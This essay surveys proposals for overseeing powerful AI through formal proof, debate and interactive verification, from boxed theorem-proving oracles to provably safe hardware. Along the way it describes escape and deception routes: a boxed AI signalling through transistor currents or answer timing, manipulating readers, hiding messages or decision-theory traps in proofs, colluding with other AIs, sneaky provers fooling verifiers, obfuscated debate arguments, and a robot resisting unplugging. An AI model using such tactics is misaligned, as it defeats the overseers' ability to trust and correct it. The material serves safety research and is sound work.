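Bob first argues that an "oracle", an AI meant only to answer questions, is safe only if its makers can give it that goal and keep the goal stable, which he thinks is hard. The restriction also makes the AI less useful. A "genie", Arbital's term for an AI that carries out orders in the world, could build technology to protect people from other AIs. An oracle could do this only by telling people how to build a genie, and then there would be no point in pretending it is an oracle. Bob thinks that if an oracle were just 0.01 per cent safer than a genie, the added safety would not be worth the lost usefulness.

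Alice responds by confining the AI to a computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and a single radio link for its answers. Bob points out that the currents in the machine's transistors affect the radio waves leaving the chamber. So Alice runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. Bob says it can still manipulate the person who reads its answers. Alice proposes not telling it about humans, and Bob replies that it could work out a great deal from its own code. She limits its answers to a few bits. Bob objects that the timing of an answer can also carry a message, so she makes the answers arrive at fixed times.

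A few bits are still enough to answer an important question. Alice would ask which of two policies is better for getting humanity out of danger from AI. Bob objects that nobody could trust the reply, because even an answer that short can be false or self-serving. The AI might pick the policy that leads to another hostile AI, with which it could coordinate in advance. The same possibility had defeated Christiano's genie protocol.

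Alice therefore gives up recommendations. People choose a theorem beforehand, the AI submits a proof in ZF, and a verifier outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise. Thermite, a powder that burns hot enough to melt steel, then destroys the verifier. The AI no longer chooses the subject, the wording or the timing. If the verifier is sound, the AI can mislead people only by withholding a proof, as with Christiano's genies. Bob agrees that "this complete system might actually work", but adds that it is now useless.

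### Pivotal use as the standard

The box would be extremely useful by ordinary standards. Alice would ask it whether ZF proves the Riemann hypothesis, and she thinks it could take mathematics further than people could in two hundred years. Bob grants that some fields would be decades ahead if mathematicians had always had such a box. But he objects that faster mathematics is one more contribution to a large pool, and that nobody has explained how it would save the world.

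He is judging the box by the standard of what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines this as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. A pivotal use of AI is one that by itself greatly reduces the danger from other advanced AI. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster published in June 2022, Yudkowsky explained why he thought nothing less would be enough. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad abilities at or above the human level.) He expected five other developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the leading developer gaining that ability, because computing power and knowledge of algorithms spread. A careful developer who builds only weak, safe systems would not stop them. His usual example of an act that would stop them is to "burn all GPUs", the processors on which developers train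 AI. He said this mildly overestimated the power required and that he did not advocate it.

The standard is much stricter about power than about safety. Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept an AI that carried out a pivotal engineering task with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. Alice's box is far safer than that, but in his view it changes far too little to meet the standard.

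Arbital's *Relevant limited AI* says that nobody has yet stated a plan that could save the world if only people could detect which theorems ZF proves. It also rejects the idea that humanity should build only proof oracles, on the grounds that people cannot coordinate well enough to stick to one kind of AI indefinitely and the oracle has no obvious use that would prevent someone from building another kind. *Pivotal act*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, similarly lists dramatic progress in proving theorems, without explaining the results to humans, among the abilities that are not pivotal, citing a 2021 conversation between Yudkowsky and the researcher Richard Ngo.

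This argument depends on nobody having a good plan for using the oracle, so one good plan would refute it. The obvious candidate is to have the oracle confirm a theorem that a particular design for a powerful AI is safe. That might well be pivotal, but somebody would first have to define "safe" in the language of the proof, and Christiano had conceded in 2010 that this might be as hard as the original problem. Critics later added that no proof can establish how a machine will behave in the physical world.

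Choosing the theorem in advance is less restrictive than it sounds, because a theorem can assert that something exists. A commenter on Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* compared the box to a good SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. For "(*a* or *b*) and (not *a* or *c*) and (not *b* or not *c*)", one solution makes *a* and *c* true and *b* false. Such a formula can describe, bit by bit, a valid proof of limited length, so a SAT solver can also detect such proofs. Conversely, if a formula has a solution, then "this formula has a solution" is a theorem, and the solution proves it.

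Christiano had earlier claimed that much useful work takes the form of constraint-satisfaction problems, in which someone looks for values that meet a list of conditions. For example, a hospital that needs a rota for 200 nurses can list the rules on rest, skills and cost, and a program can check any proposed rota against them. A chip designer can do the same for the layout of wires. A commenter on the dialogue points out that the owner of a one-bit box can still recover a solution digit by digit, but machines that coordinate their refusals could steer the result, as in Christiano's genie protocol. The same commenter notes that an AI that sometimes declines to answer can cause trouble anyway.

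None of these problems is pivotal, but they make "useless" misleading outside Yudkowsky's standard. They also suggest that a counterexample might be a design problem whose solution would greatly reduce the danger from AI and whose requirements people can write down completely.

### Posing the theorem

Bob, speaking as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the name that the Singularity Institute took in 2013, argues that a proof box would not speed up even AI safety research by much. If MIRI had owned the box throughout its history, he estimates, its field would be "maybe a week or a month ahead". He says that most of the work is thinking of the theorems, and that researchers there very rarely know exactly which theorem they want to prove without knowing whether it is true. That situation has never lasted more than about seven days at a time.

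If a field spends a share *p* of its working time proving statements that somebody has already written down, instant proofs multiply its speed by 1/(1 − *p*). Saving a month in ten years makes *p* equal to 1/120, so the field speeds up by less than 1 per cent. If *p* were 0.9, the field would move ten times as fast.

Mathematics has examples at both extremes. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and mathematicians were still trying to prove it when Yudkowsky wrote the dialogue, so the difficulty was in proving it, not stating it. In 1928, David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a method that would decide whether any given formula of logic is valid. Nobody could prove that no such method exists until someone had defined exactly what a method is. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each supplied a definition and the proof in 1936. Before then, a box that accepted only finished statements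 would have been no help, because nobody could have written the statement.

Bob's claim about his own field is plausible, since MIRI worked on problems that were still vague. But his evidence is one insider's recollection of a small institute. The formula also assumes that people would go on working in the same way, and easy access to proofs might change how they pose theorems. A researcher with 50 rival definitions of a trustworthy AI could use the box to check whether each one implies some property that a good definition should have, and continue with those that pass. Much of what Bob calls thinking of the theorem might be a search of this kind, which people now do slowly in their heads. It would count against his claim if young and poorly defined fields sped up sharply once their members had powerful provers, and support it if provers settled old conjectures while new theories appeared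 no faster than before.

The design of Alice's box also favours his conclusion, because the box burns the proof. Mathematicians often learn more from a proof than from the fact that the theorem is true, since the proof may contain a method that works elsewhere. A box that released the proof would contribute more to a field like Bob's, but the machine could then hide a message in its choice of proof.

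### Letting the machine choose the theorem

Alice suggests that the AI could propose theorems as well as prove them. It might show researchers the form of a "tiling agent", MIRI's term for an AI that can build successors it has good reason to trust. This would help with the part that Bob called the bottleneck.

Bob now worries about safety again, because an outline of a framework for AI, with a proof about it, might contain "some deadly trick of decision theory" that lets the machine take over. He says that MIRI has found many such traps, including Pascal's mugging, in which somebody controls an agent by claiming to offer it a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. A machine could give a valid proof that its framework has one attractive property and leave out that agents built on it are easy to blackmail. A verdict on a theorem that people chose also carries at most one bit of information, while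 a theorem statement that fills a page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, can carry 24,000.

His objection assumes that researchers would build on the framework, or at least be influenced by it, and that they would miss the trap. Both assumptions seem reasonable if the machine is much cleverer than they are. He also assumes that the suggestions must come from the same untrusted machine, which is easier to dispute. Mathematicians, or a simple program that people understand, could list 1,000 candidate theorems and submit each one to the box. The machine could not add its own ideas to the list, and could influence people only by choosing which true theorems to leave unproved, which would give it at most 1,000 bits of influence.

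Whether this would work depends on how much intelligence it takes to pose a good theorem. If a simple program can fill a list with statements worth proving, Alice can get useful results without reopening the channel. If only a very capable AI can do it, Bob's objection stands, and researchers must choose between a safe AI that proves only the theorems they think of themselves and a more helpful one that they cannot trust. *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* ends with a more general warning that anyone who proposes a restricted AI should explain how it would save the world, because the details often show that the plan is either not very safe or not very useful.

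### Item 30 and the answer to it

In *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky extended the argument from proofs to everything an AI might produce. In item 30 he claims that no output of an AGI is pivotal, checkable by humans, and safe to use after checking. If people cannot already carry out a pivotal act themselves, he reasons, the AI's plan must depend on facts about the world that it has discovered and they have not, so they cannot work out everything the plan will do. An AI whose plans they could follow completely would be much weaker than humans in that area, and so could not help them. He supports this in two neighbouring items, arguing that a powerful AI considers options people have not thought of and that its outputs take effect through a world nobody fully understands.

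The argument is strong for a new drug or a political strategy, whose value depends on everything that happens after people use it. It is weaker when the property that matters is formal, because a proof checker can confirm arguments too long for anyone to follow, so people can check some outputs they could never have produced. Refuting item 30 would require finding an output whose formal properties are enough to make it both safe and pivotal. Yudkowsky wrote that "there are no pivotal weak acts" and that there is no reason why one should exist. His evidence was mainly that people had looked for one without success, and also that stopping every other developer generally takes a great deal of power.

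Christiano replied two weeks later in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, but he called the idea of a pivotal act misguided. Aligned AI systems, meaning those that try to do what people want, could advance safety research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and use up opportunities that a hostile AI would need to grow. Together these could greatly reduce the risk without any one being decisive. He also thought the search for a single act led to unrealistic ideas of what AI companies should do. A company with enough power to restrict everyone else's computers could dictate a new world order, and governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence.

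Other writers criticised the standard too. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* accepts that humanity needs a large change of course but objects to getting all of it from a single act by one person, institution or AI. The LessWrong post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* asks people not to stretch the term. A commenter on the post complained that the concept replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder to solve, and challenged readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years.

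Much of the disagreement about Alice's box is therefore about what standard to judge it by. Bob and Alice could agree that it would advance some fields of mathematics by decades and still disagree about whether it is worth building. If many contributions gradually reduce the danger from AI, the box cannot be faulted for being only one of them. But if the danger ends only when somebody stops every reckless developer, decades of progress in number theory may make no difference.

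Christiano's reply does not by itself show that the box would be useful. The systems he described are already aligned, and they help by proposing ideas, finding problems with those ideas and suggesting changes, none of which Alice's machine can do. If Bob is right that the hard part is posing the theorem, someone could reject pivotal use as a standard and still expect the box to help little with safety research.

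### Whether checking is easier than generating

Christiano also thought item 30 was "probably wrong and clearly overconfident" about checking. He wrote that in practical research and development, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He gave no examples, and had warned that he was stating most of his disagreements without argument. Experience in research and development also comes mostly from people who are not much cleverer than their reviewers and seldom try to deceive them.

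John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, attacked the general claim that checking is easier than generating later in 2022. He suspected that many people had picked it up from the study of NP. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in this class are much harder to solve than to check. But NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so this belief shows only that checking is easier than generating when checking is easy. His counterexample was the task of writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops. Anybody can do this, for instance with a single line that prints "hello", but Turing showed that no method can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

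A commenter replied that someone who orders a program does not have to judge every program and can send back any that doesn't obviously halt. The commenter thought that people's intuitions come from ordinary experience, in which reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. The response was that reviewers and investigators don't have to catch everything. If missing one error in a paper were punishable by death, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Checking becomes hard when the checker has to be right about every possible case and an adversary is looking for one that will fool it.

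The commenter conceded that verifying that arbitrary software is secure is much harder than writing secure software. But people can usually confirm a security hole quickly once someone points it out, so they could use AI systems to look for faults in one another's work. Another participant doubted that this would be enough, because a customer could confirm and repair one fault after another without ever learning that none remain.

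A proof oracle avoids the problem in the halting example because it has to supply a certificate. Another commenter pointed out that the example gives no support for the claim that the program halts. If the program's author adds a proof, a checker can confirm it, and if the proof is too hard to check, the customer can reject both the program and the proof. Similarly, someone can easily make a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two large primes, but a stranger would find it very hard to confirm that property unless the maker also supplied the primes. A sound checker that requires certificates will reject some good answers, but an adversary cannot exploit the difficulty of judging uncertified ones.

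Certificates do not help when nobody can state what they should certify. One participant raised the case of a plan that might contain a hidden message capable of ending the world. If the message exists, somebody can point to it, but its absence is hard to verify even for someone who can see the plan. Necula and Lee's proofs could establish the absence of forbidden memory accesses, but only because somebody could define which memory was forbidden. No one has a comparable definition of a harmful message, and if an AI proposed one, people would have to judge without a certificate whether it matched what they meant.

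## Interactive proofs for answers that have no formal proof, 2018 to 2026

Researchers who wanted to require proof for every answer, even to questions that nobody could state formally, tried to broaden what counts as a proof. In their schemes, a checker, who may be a person, questions the untrusted machine or watches two machines debate.

### Proof by questioning

*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares a written proof to a book, whose reader can check the text but cannot ask the author anything. In an interactive proof, a weak but trusted verifier questions a powerful, untrusted prover before accepting or rejecting its claim. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s, and *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) translates its definition into the language of Isabelle, a proof checker. The definition requires that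 an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, and that any prover has only a small probability, called the soundness error, of convincing it of a false one.

The sumcheck protocol is more powerful than the coin-tossing test because it can settle questions about counting. A single solution proves that a logical formula has a solution, but nobody knows a short certificate for the exact number of solutions. For example, if 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression *a* + *b* − *ab* equals 1 when the formula "*a* or *b*" is true and 0 when it is false. Its values over the four combinations of *a* and *b* therefore add up to the number of solutions, 3. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the sum is 4, and both sides calculate with remainders after division by 101.

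1. The verifier asks for the sum over *b* alone, as a straight-line formula in *a*. The correct reply is *a* + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. The prover needs them to add up to 4, so it sends a false formula, such as 2*a* + 1.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 10, and puts it in place of *a*. The false formula gives 21 and the correct one gives 11, so the prover now has to defend 21.
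3. The verifier asks for the original expression with *a* = 10, as a formula in *b*. The correct reply is 10 − 9*b*, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. The prover needs 21, so it sends another false formula, such as 10 + *b*.
4. The verifier picks a random value for *b*, say 7. The prover's formula gives 17. The verifier works out 10 + 7 − 70 = −53 for itself, which is 48 after adding 101, and rejects the claim.

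Two different straight lines cross at most once, so each random choice gives a lying prover at most a 1 in 101 chance of escaping detection. Over both choices the chance is at most 2 in 101, about 2 per cent, and the chance of escaping in all four of four independent runs is less than one in six million. With only four combinations, the verifier could have done the counting itself, but a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰. For that formula, the verifier needs only 100 rounds of this kind, with a prime larger than 101, and one calculation of its own at the end.

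*Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (2018) notes that methods like this one work for every problem in PSPACE. PSPACE contains the questions that a program can answer with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, however long the program takes. It includes all of NP and, most computer scientists believe, much more.

But the verifier had to turn the formula into arithmetic and then set *a* to 10, although only 0 and 1 have a meaning. Nobody can do this with human judgement. A lawyer can say whether a contract clause is fair, but cannot assess a clause that is "10 true". Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, explain that the classical results need a mathematical description of the whole computation, so they do not carry over to a computation that consults a black box, such as human judgement, which people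 can query but not look inside.

### Debate between two AI systems

Interactive proofs can use a second AI in place of algebra. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and that a human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each system for winning, so whatever one gains the other loses.

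Their example of counting primes shows how a judge can settle a question that is too big to examine. Suppose one debater claims there are 19 primes up to 64, when there are 18. It has to split the total between the two halves of the range, and it claims 11 in the lower half, which is correct, and 8 in the upper half, where there are 7. The opponent picks the upper half. The debater splits that range too, and the opponent again picks a half with a false count. After six splits one number is left, perhaps 51, which the debater has to call prime. The judge finds that 51 is 3 × 17, and the opponent wins. For the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, the debate would take 100 splits, and the judge would still test only one number.

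Without debate, the judge can answer only the questions it could solve alone. If one AI supplies a certificate, the judge can answer questions in NP. Each reply after that, from alternating sides, takes the judge one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. Irving and colleagues observed that when the number of statements can grow with the length of the question, a judge limited to polynomial time (a running time bounded by a fixed power of that length) can decide any question in PSPACE. Unlike the algebraic method, debate still works when the judge is a black box. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge need not read the whole transcript. For any problem that debate can decide, the number of queries to the transcript only has to grow with the logarithm of the problem's size.

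These theorems assume optimal play, in which both debaters find the best possible statement, and Irving and colleagues called them analogies only. In practice, their proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they considered an empirical matter that might vary by setting. If the claim holds, debate can help when a long plan may contain a harmful message, because the opponent can point to the dangerous passage before anyone has read the rest. The proposal also assumes that neither debater can gain by helping the other, and Christiano's genie protocol failed because it relied on a similar assumption.

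Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few of its pixels. When two debaters with opposing answers chose which pixels to reveal, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four. The debaters could select misleading pixels but could not alter them, a protection that debates in ordinary language lack.

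### Provers trained to satisfy a verifier

Debate needs a judge for every dispute. An option that takes less work is to train one AI to write answers that a weaker program can check. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained two neural networks together. They trained the verifier to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, and the prover to make the verifier answer "yes" whatever the correct answer was. When the question was whether an image contained a blue plus sign, the prover learned to send the coordinates of the sign, and the verifier learned to look there. If there was no plus sign, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it.

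This procedure emerges without being programmed, but only if the game has the right order of moves. If the prover must choose its strategy first, its best choice is to send messages that carry no information, because the verifier could exploit anything else. If the verifier sees the question before choosing its strategy, it can adopt the rule "always say yes" when the answer is yes, and it learns nothing about checking. Anil and colleagues considered eight arrangements and found only two in which a stable outcome always amounts to a sound and complete proof system. In both, the verifier commits to its strategy first, before it sees the question. They also found that provers could easily deceive a verifier trained only with helpful provers.

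In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to large language models solving grade-school mathematics problems. Training a model purely for correct answers made its solutions long and eventually almost unreadable, and people given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them. The researchers then trained one model in two roles, rewarding it in the helpful role for correct solutions that convinced a small verifier and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convinced it. After each round, they trained a new verifier on the solutions collected so far.

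The helpful solutions became more accurate and easier for people to judge. The verifiers also became harder to fool, although this depended on their size. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood every attack that Kirchner and colleagues tried after the first round, while attackers could exploit verifiers with a thousandth until the fourth round after that. Training became unstable when the verifier was much smaller than this, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust.

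The helpful prover remained less accurate than a model trained only for correctness, a gap known as the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) proposed to reduce it by training one model only to solve problems and a second to translate the solutions into a form that a weaker system can check.

A learned verifier may have a weakness that nobody has found. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues avoided this by writing the verifier themselves and training only the prover. Their verifier has to be sound for every input and every possible prover. The prover only has to succeed on most inputs drawn from some range, because a trained network will sometimes fail.

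Amit and colleagues tested this on greatest common divisors, with the certificate that McConnell and colleagues had used. Given 212 and 159, the model has to answer 53 and then supply the integers 1 and −1, since 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53. The researchers trained small models, with 6.3 million parameters, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training method | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
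|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none attempted |
| Examples of valid proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for proofs the verifier accepted | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples that included steps of the calculation | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The second model was almost always right but could prove only about three in five of its answers. The verifier could not accept a wrong answer, but a user who insisted on proof would have discarded more than a third of the model's answers, nearly all of them correct. Showing the model the intermediate steps removed most of this loss. Rewards from the verifier also helped, but the training run took more than a month. AI developers later trained provers with the same kind of reward, using Lean as the verifier.

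The definition allows many rounds of questions, but in the experiment the verifier asked none and the prover sent one message, so the proof was an ordinary certificate. Each task also needed its own model and its own verifier. The method guarantees as much as a proof checker does, but it covers only questions for which somebody can write a sound verifier, while debate was meant for all the others.

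### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI tested debate with people as both debaters and judges, often on physics problems. They fixed several problems by changing the rules. For example, a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was most convenient. The new rules prevented this by letting the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that had not seen the rest of the debate. But in *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a problem they could not fix, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument that both sides know contains a mistake, but neither can find it.

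They illustrated it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody knew how to factor. The honest debater says that it has smaller prime factors, because a reliable test shows that it is not prime. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but anyone who could always tell which one could factor the number. The honest debater can therefore say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test is reliable.

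Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would fool anyone, because the judge might accept that factoring is harder than testing whether a number is prime. They worried more about the physics arguments. To build one, a debater picks a claim that sounds relevant and is about 50 per cent likely to be true if the debater's answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater has either reached something true or made enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

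If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2 per cent chance of finding it. Otherwise, the judge sees what an honest argument of the same length would have shown. The theorem about PSPACE still holds, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. This class contains the claims that have a written proof of reasonable length, which an efficient checker can verify using coin tosses. So in the worst case, debate covers little more than certificates already did.

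Their finding also supports the objection that valuable questions lack certificates. An expert may have good reason to be 90 per cent sure of an answer but be unable to give an argument that a layperson can check step by step, because much of the expert's confidence comes from experience. An honest AI that had learned to recognise good answers could be in the same position.

### Requiring arguments that survive small errors

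One reply was to design debates that an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras did in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a version in which the prover goes through a computation step by step, stating how likely each possible next step is. The opponent can stop the prover at any step, and the judge then settles only that step. However, the prover has to produce the complete argument in a form that people could follow, which may be impractical. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the human-readable version of a computation can be far longer than the one an AI uses. For example, if its length is the square of the original's, a computation of a million steps becomes one of a trillion.

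*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returned to debates that examine only part of an argument, but no longer asked the opponent to find the flaw. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and the opponent, called the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover must then choose a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong and say whether the estimate is too high or too low. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins.

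Suppose the prover's argument needs all of 1,000 subclaims to be true, and the estimator gives each a probability of 99.9 per cent. If the subclaims are independent, the chance that they are all true is only about 37 per cent, so the argument fails. A dishonest prover who doesn't know where the flaw is can't tell which probability to challenge. But an honest prover with the same kind of argument also loses, because each probability is only 0.1 percentage points too low, which is too little to be worth disputing. The protocol therefore accepts only stable arguments, whose conclusions do not change when the probabilities of the subclaims change slightly.

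The protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues relies on stable arguments for its usefulness but not for its safety. An honest estimator can still defeat a false argument that is unstable, but some true arguments fail because they have no stable version. In the terms used for certificates, the protocol is sound but not complete. This is a reasonable trade-off, since few people would want to rely on a conclusion that depends on 1,000 human judgements all being exactly right.

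The guarantee needed a correction. The first version defined stability using conditional probabilities, the chance that one subclaim is true given that others are, and this made its main theorem wrong. Three of the researchers found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version instead limits changes in the probability of each individual subclaim. Conventional mathematical papers contain such errors fairly often, but this one affected the case for trusting the checking method.

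The corrected theorem still had two weaknesses. It limited lies only on average over many questions, so a prover might get away with a rare but disastrous one. The honest estimator's winning strategy also depended on how the dishonest prover behaved. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed both weaknesses with a protocol in which the opponent can either show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the prover loses, or pick a subclaim for further debate.

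Their example is a claim that people should believe if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose the prover says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, no more than half do, so the prover must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers. An opponent who picks at random from the papers the prover counted has at least a one in four chance of choosing one of these. If the prover instead relies on 50 papers out of 99, the opponent can win by pointing out that a single mistake would reverse the majority.

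The chance of catching a lie shrinks as the debate goes deeper. If it is one in four at each of five levels, a single debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching the lie, and reaching 99 per cent confidence takes about 4,700 debates. That is still far fewer than the roughly 9.5 billion claims at the bottom of an argument with 99 subclaims at every level. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better on the same question. A substantially more efficient method must therefore assume something about how people judge.

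In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026), Chen and colleagues doubted that the second AI was needed. Debate requires two systems of equal ability, at least one of which has been given a reason to be truthful, and they thought this might be unrealistic. They returned to a single prover, although earlier researchers had shown that no such method can work for every computation that consults a black box. Their method works when changing a small share of the human answers would not change the result. If a result depends on 100,000 human judgements and can survive errors in 1 per cent of them, a prover must falsify more than 1,000 to change it. Checking 460 at random would then reveal at least one false answer about 99 per cent of the time. They also showed that a debate can be turned into a dialogue with one prover, with the same guarantees, if the honest opponent needs only modest computing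 power.

### Depending on the judge

These methods can handle questions that Lean cannot, such as whether a contract is fair or a statistical assumption is justified. But *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly. That assumption is reasonable for Lean's kernel but not for a person or a language model.

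Chen and colleagues suggest reducing random mistakes by asking several people or rephrasing the question. If judges are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of one another, a majority of three is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. These methods do not help when the judges share a misconception, and a dishonest debater has an incentive to steer the argument towards one. The theorems do not rule this out, because they treat the judge's answers as correct by definition. They guarantee roughly that the outcome will match the one people would reach if they judged every part of the argument. Debate therefore does not protect people from a dangerous sentence that they would fail to recognise as dangerous, even if it leads them straight to that sentence.

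Experiments with judges have given mixed results. Kirchner and colleagues cite one study in which debates between people did not make judges with limited time more accurate, and another in which language models trained to be persuasive did help non-expert judges. Most of this research used questions about a short story, and debaters could support their answers with verified quotations. In Kirchner and colleagues' own work, people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as training went on, although they warn that this part was a pilot study with design flaws. The problems were at grade-school level, and the solutions had been optimised to fool a small program, not a person.

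Users who doubt Lean's kernel can recheck a proof with an independent kernel, but they can only check a human judge's decision by asking another human, who may well make the same mistake.

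## Provably safe AI: proposals from 2012 to 2024

Debate gives up formal proof so that an AI can answer vaguer questions. Other researchers kept formal proof but wanted to use it to show that a program, a machine or a single action meets a safety requirement. An AI could then write software or run a power grid, as long as it provided a proof with everything it did. This could make it far more useful than an oracle that only proves theorems, but people would have to describe the relevant part of the world in a proof checker's language.

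### Building outward from limited machines

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed an early version of this plan. In *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good* (2012), he imagined a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It would stop people from unplugging it, because it couldn't win games while unplugged, and it would try to get money and computers, because both would improve its chess. Its makers could give it an aversion to each bad behaviour they thought of, but if they made it averse to going within ten feet of a cash machine, for example, it might stand ten feet away and rob people there.

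In *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013), Omohundro proposed starting with machines that are provably limited. They should run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, shut down reliably in specified conditions, and improve themselves only in ways that preserve these limits. Engineers can define these limits without defining human values, much as Necula and Lee could define which memory a program may access. The limits would also stop a machine from gathering more resources, which Omohundro expected it to attempt whatever its goal.

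Later machines would have fewer limits. *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013) compares the process to building a stone arch, which is stable once complete but unstable halfway through. Ancient builders laid the stones on a wooden form and removed the form when the arch was complete. Provably limited machines would similarly help people design more powerful successors and prove them safe. In an example from Omohundro's 2011 slides, *Design Principles for Safe AGI*, the first generation would run on ordinary computers and help design better hardware for the second.

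A proof about the first machine does not cover the second, so each generation needs its own. The earlier machine can find that proof, and people only have to check it. But each generation also needs a new specification, and the later ones would have to describe human values and good government. Omohundro hoped the early machines would help write these specifications too. Christiano had run into the same problem in 2010, when he needed a formal definition of "friendly". Scaffolding postpones this problem but does not solve it.

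Omohundro also warned that "theorems are only as good as the models they are based on". A machine trying to break its constraints will look for situations that the theorem's model describes wrongly. He cited an attack in which one virtual machine stole a decryption key from another on the same computer. The two were supposed to be separate, but they shared a store of recently used instructions, and the store's behaviour leaked the key. He therefore wanted machines whose goals favour their constraints, in addition to the proofs. This gives up one attraction of a proof oracle, that nobody needs to know the AI's goals.

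Omohundro also worried about the software underneath the proof. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, had described a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code) that secretly inserts a back door into Unix. The compiler also inserts the same trick into any new version of itself, so nobody can find it by reading the source code of either program. A correct proof about the source code would not rule it out either. Omohundro proposed starting with the proof checker, which is short enough for people to write and inspect directly on any machine, and using it to establish trust in each layer above.

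### Hardware that runs only proved programs

Ten years later, Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark published a much more ambitious plan, *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023). It extended proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a proof that it obeys the user's safety policy, to physical devices and institutions. They defined a provably compliant system as any hardware, software or social system that provably meets a formal specification. A provable contract is a rule that secure hardware enforces by checking a formal condition before it allows a physical action. Provably compliant hardware is controlled by such a contract, for instance a graphics processor (GPU) that runs only programs with valid proofs. A meta-contract governs how people may create or change other contracts, and might specify a voting procedure.

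Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro illustrate their 2023 plan with a terrorist group that uses AI to design a deadly virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. Under their scheme, GPUs would not run the design program without a safety certificate, and the program would not release a design without a proof that it was safe for humans. The DNA synthesiser and the drones would also need proofs before they operated. Any one of these checks would stop the attack if it worked, but some are harder to build than others. Engineers can define what it means for a chip to run only programs with valid proofs, but proving that a molecule is safe for humans requires a formal account of human biology.

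For this reason Tegmark and Omohundro recommended starting with requirements that people can already write down, such as "nobody can log in to this computer without valid credentials". They thought nuclear weapons and biological laboratories should come first, and noted that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was "00000000". GPUs, the factories that make them and their supply chains would come next.

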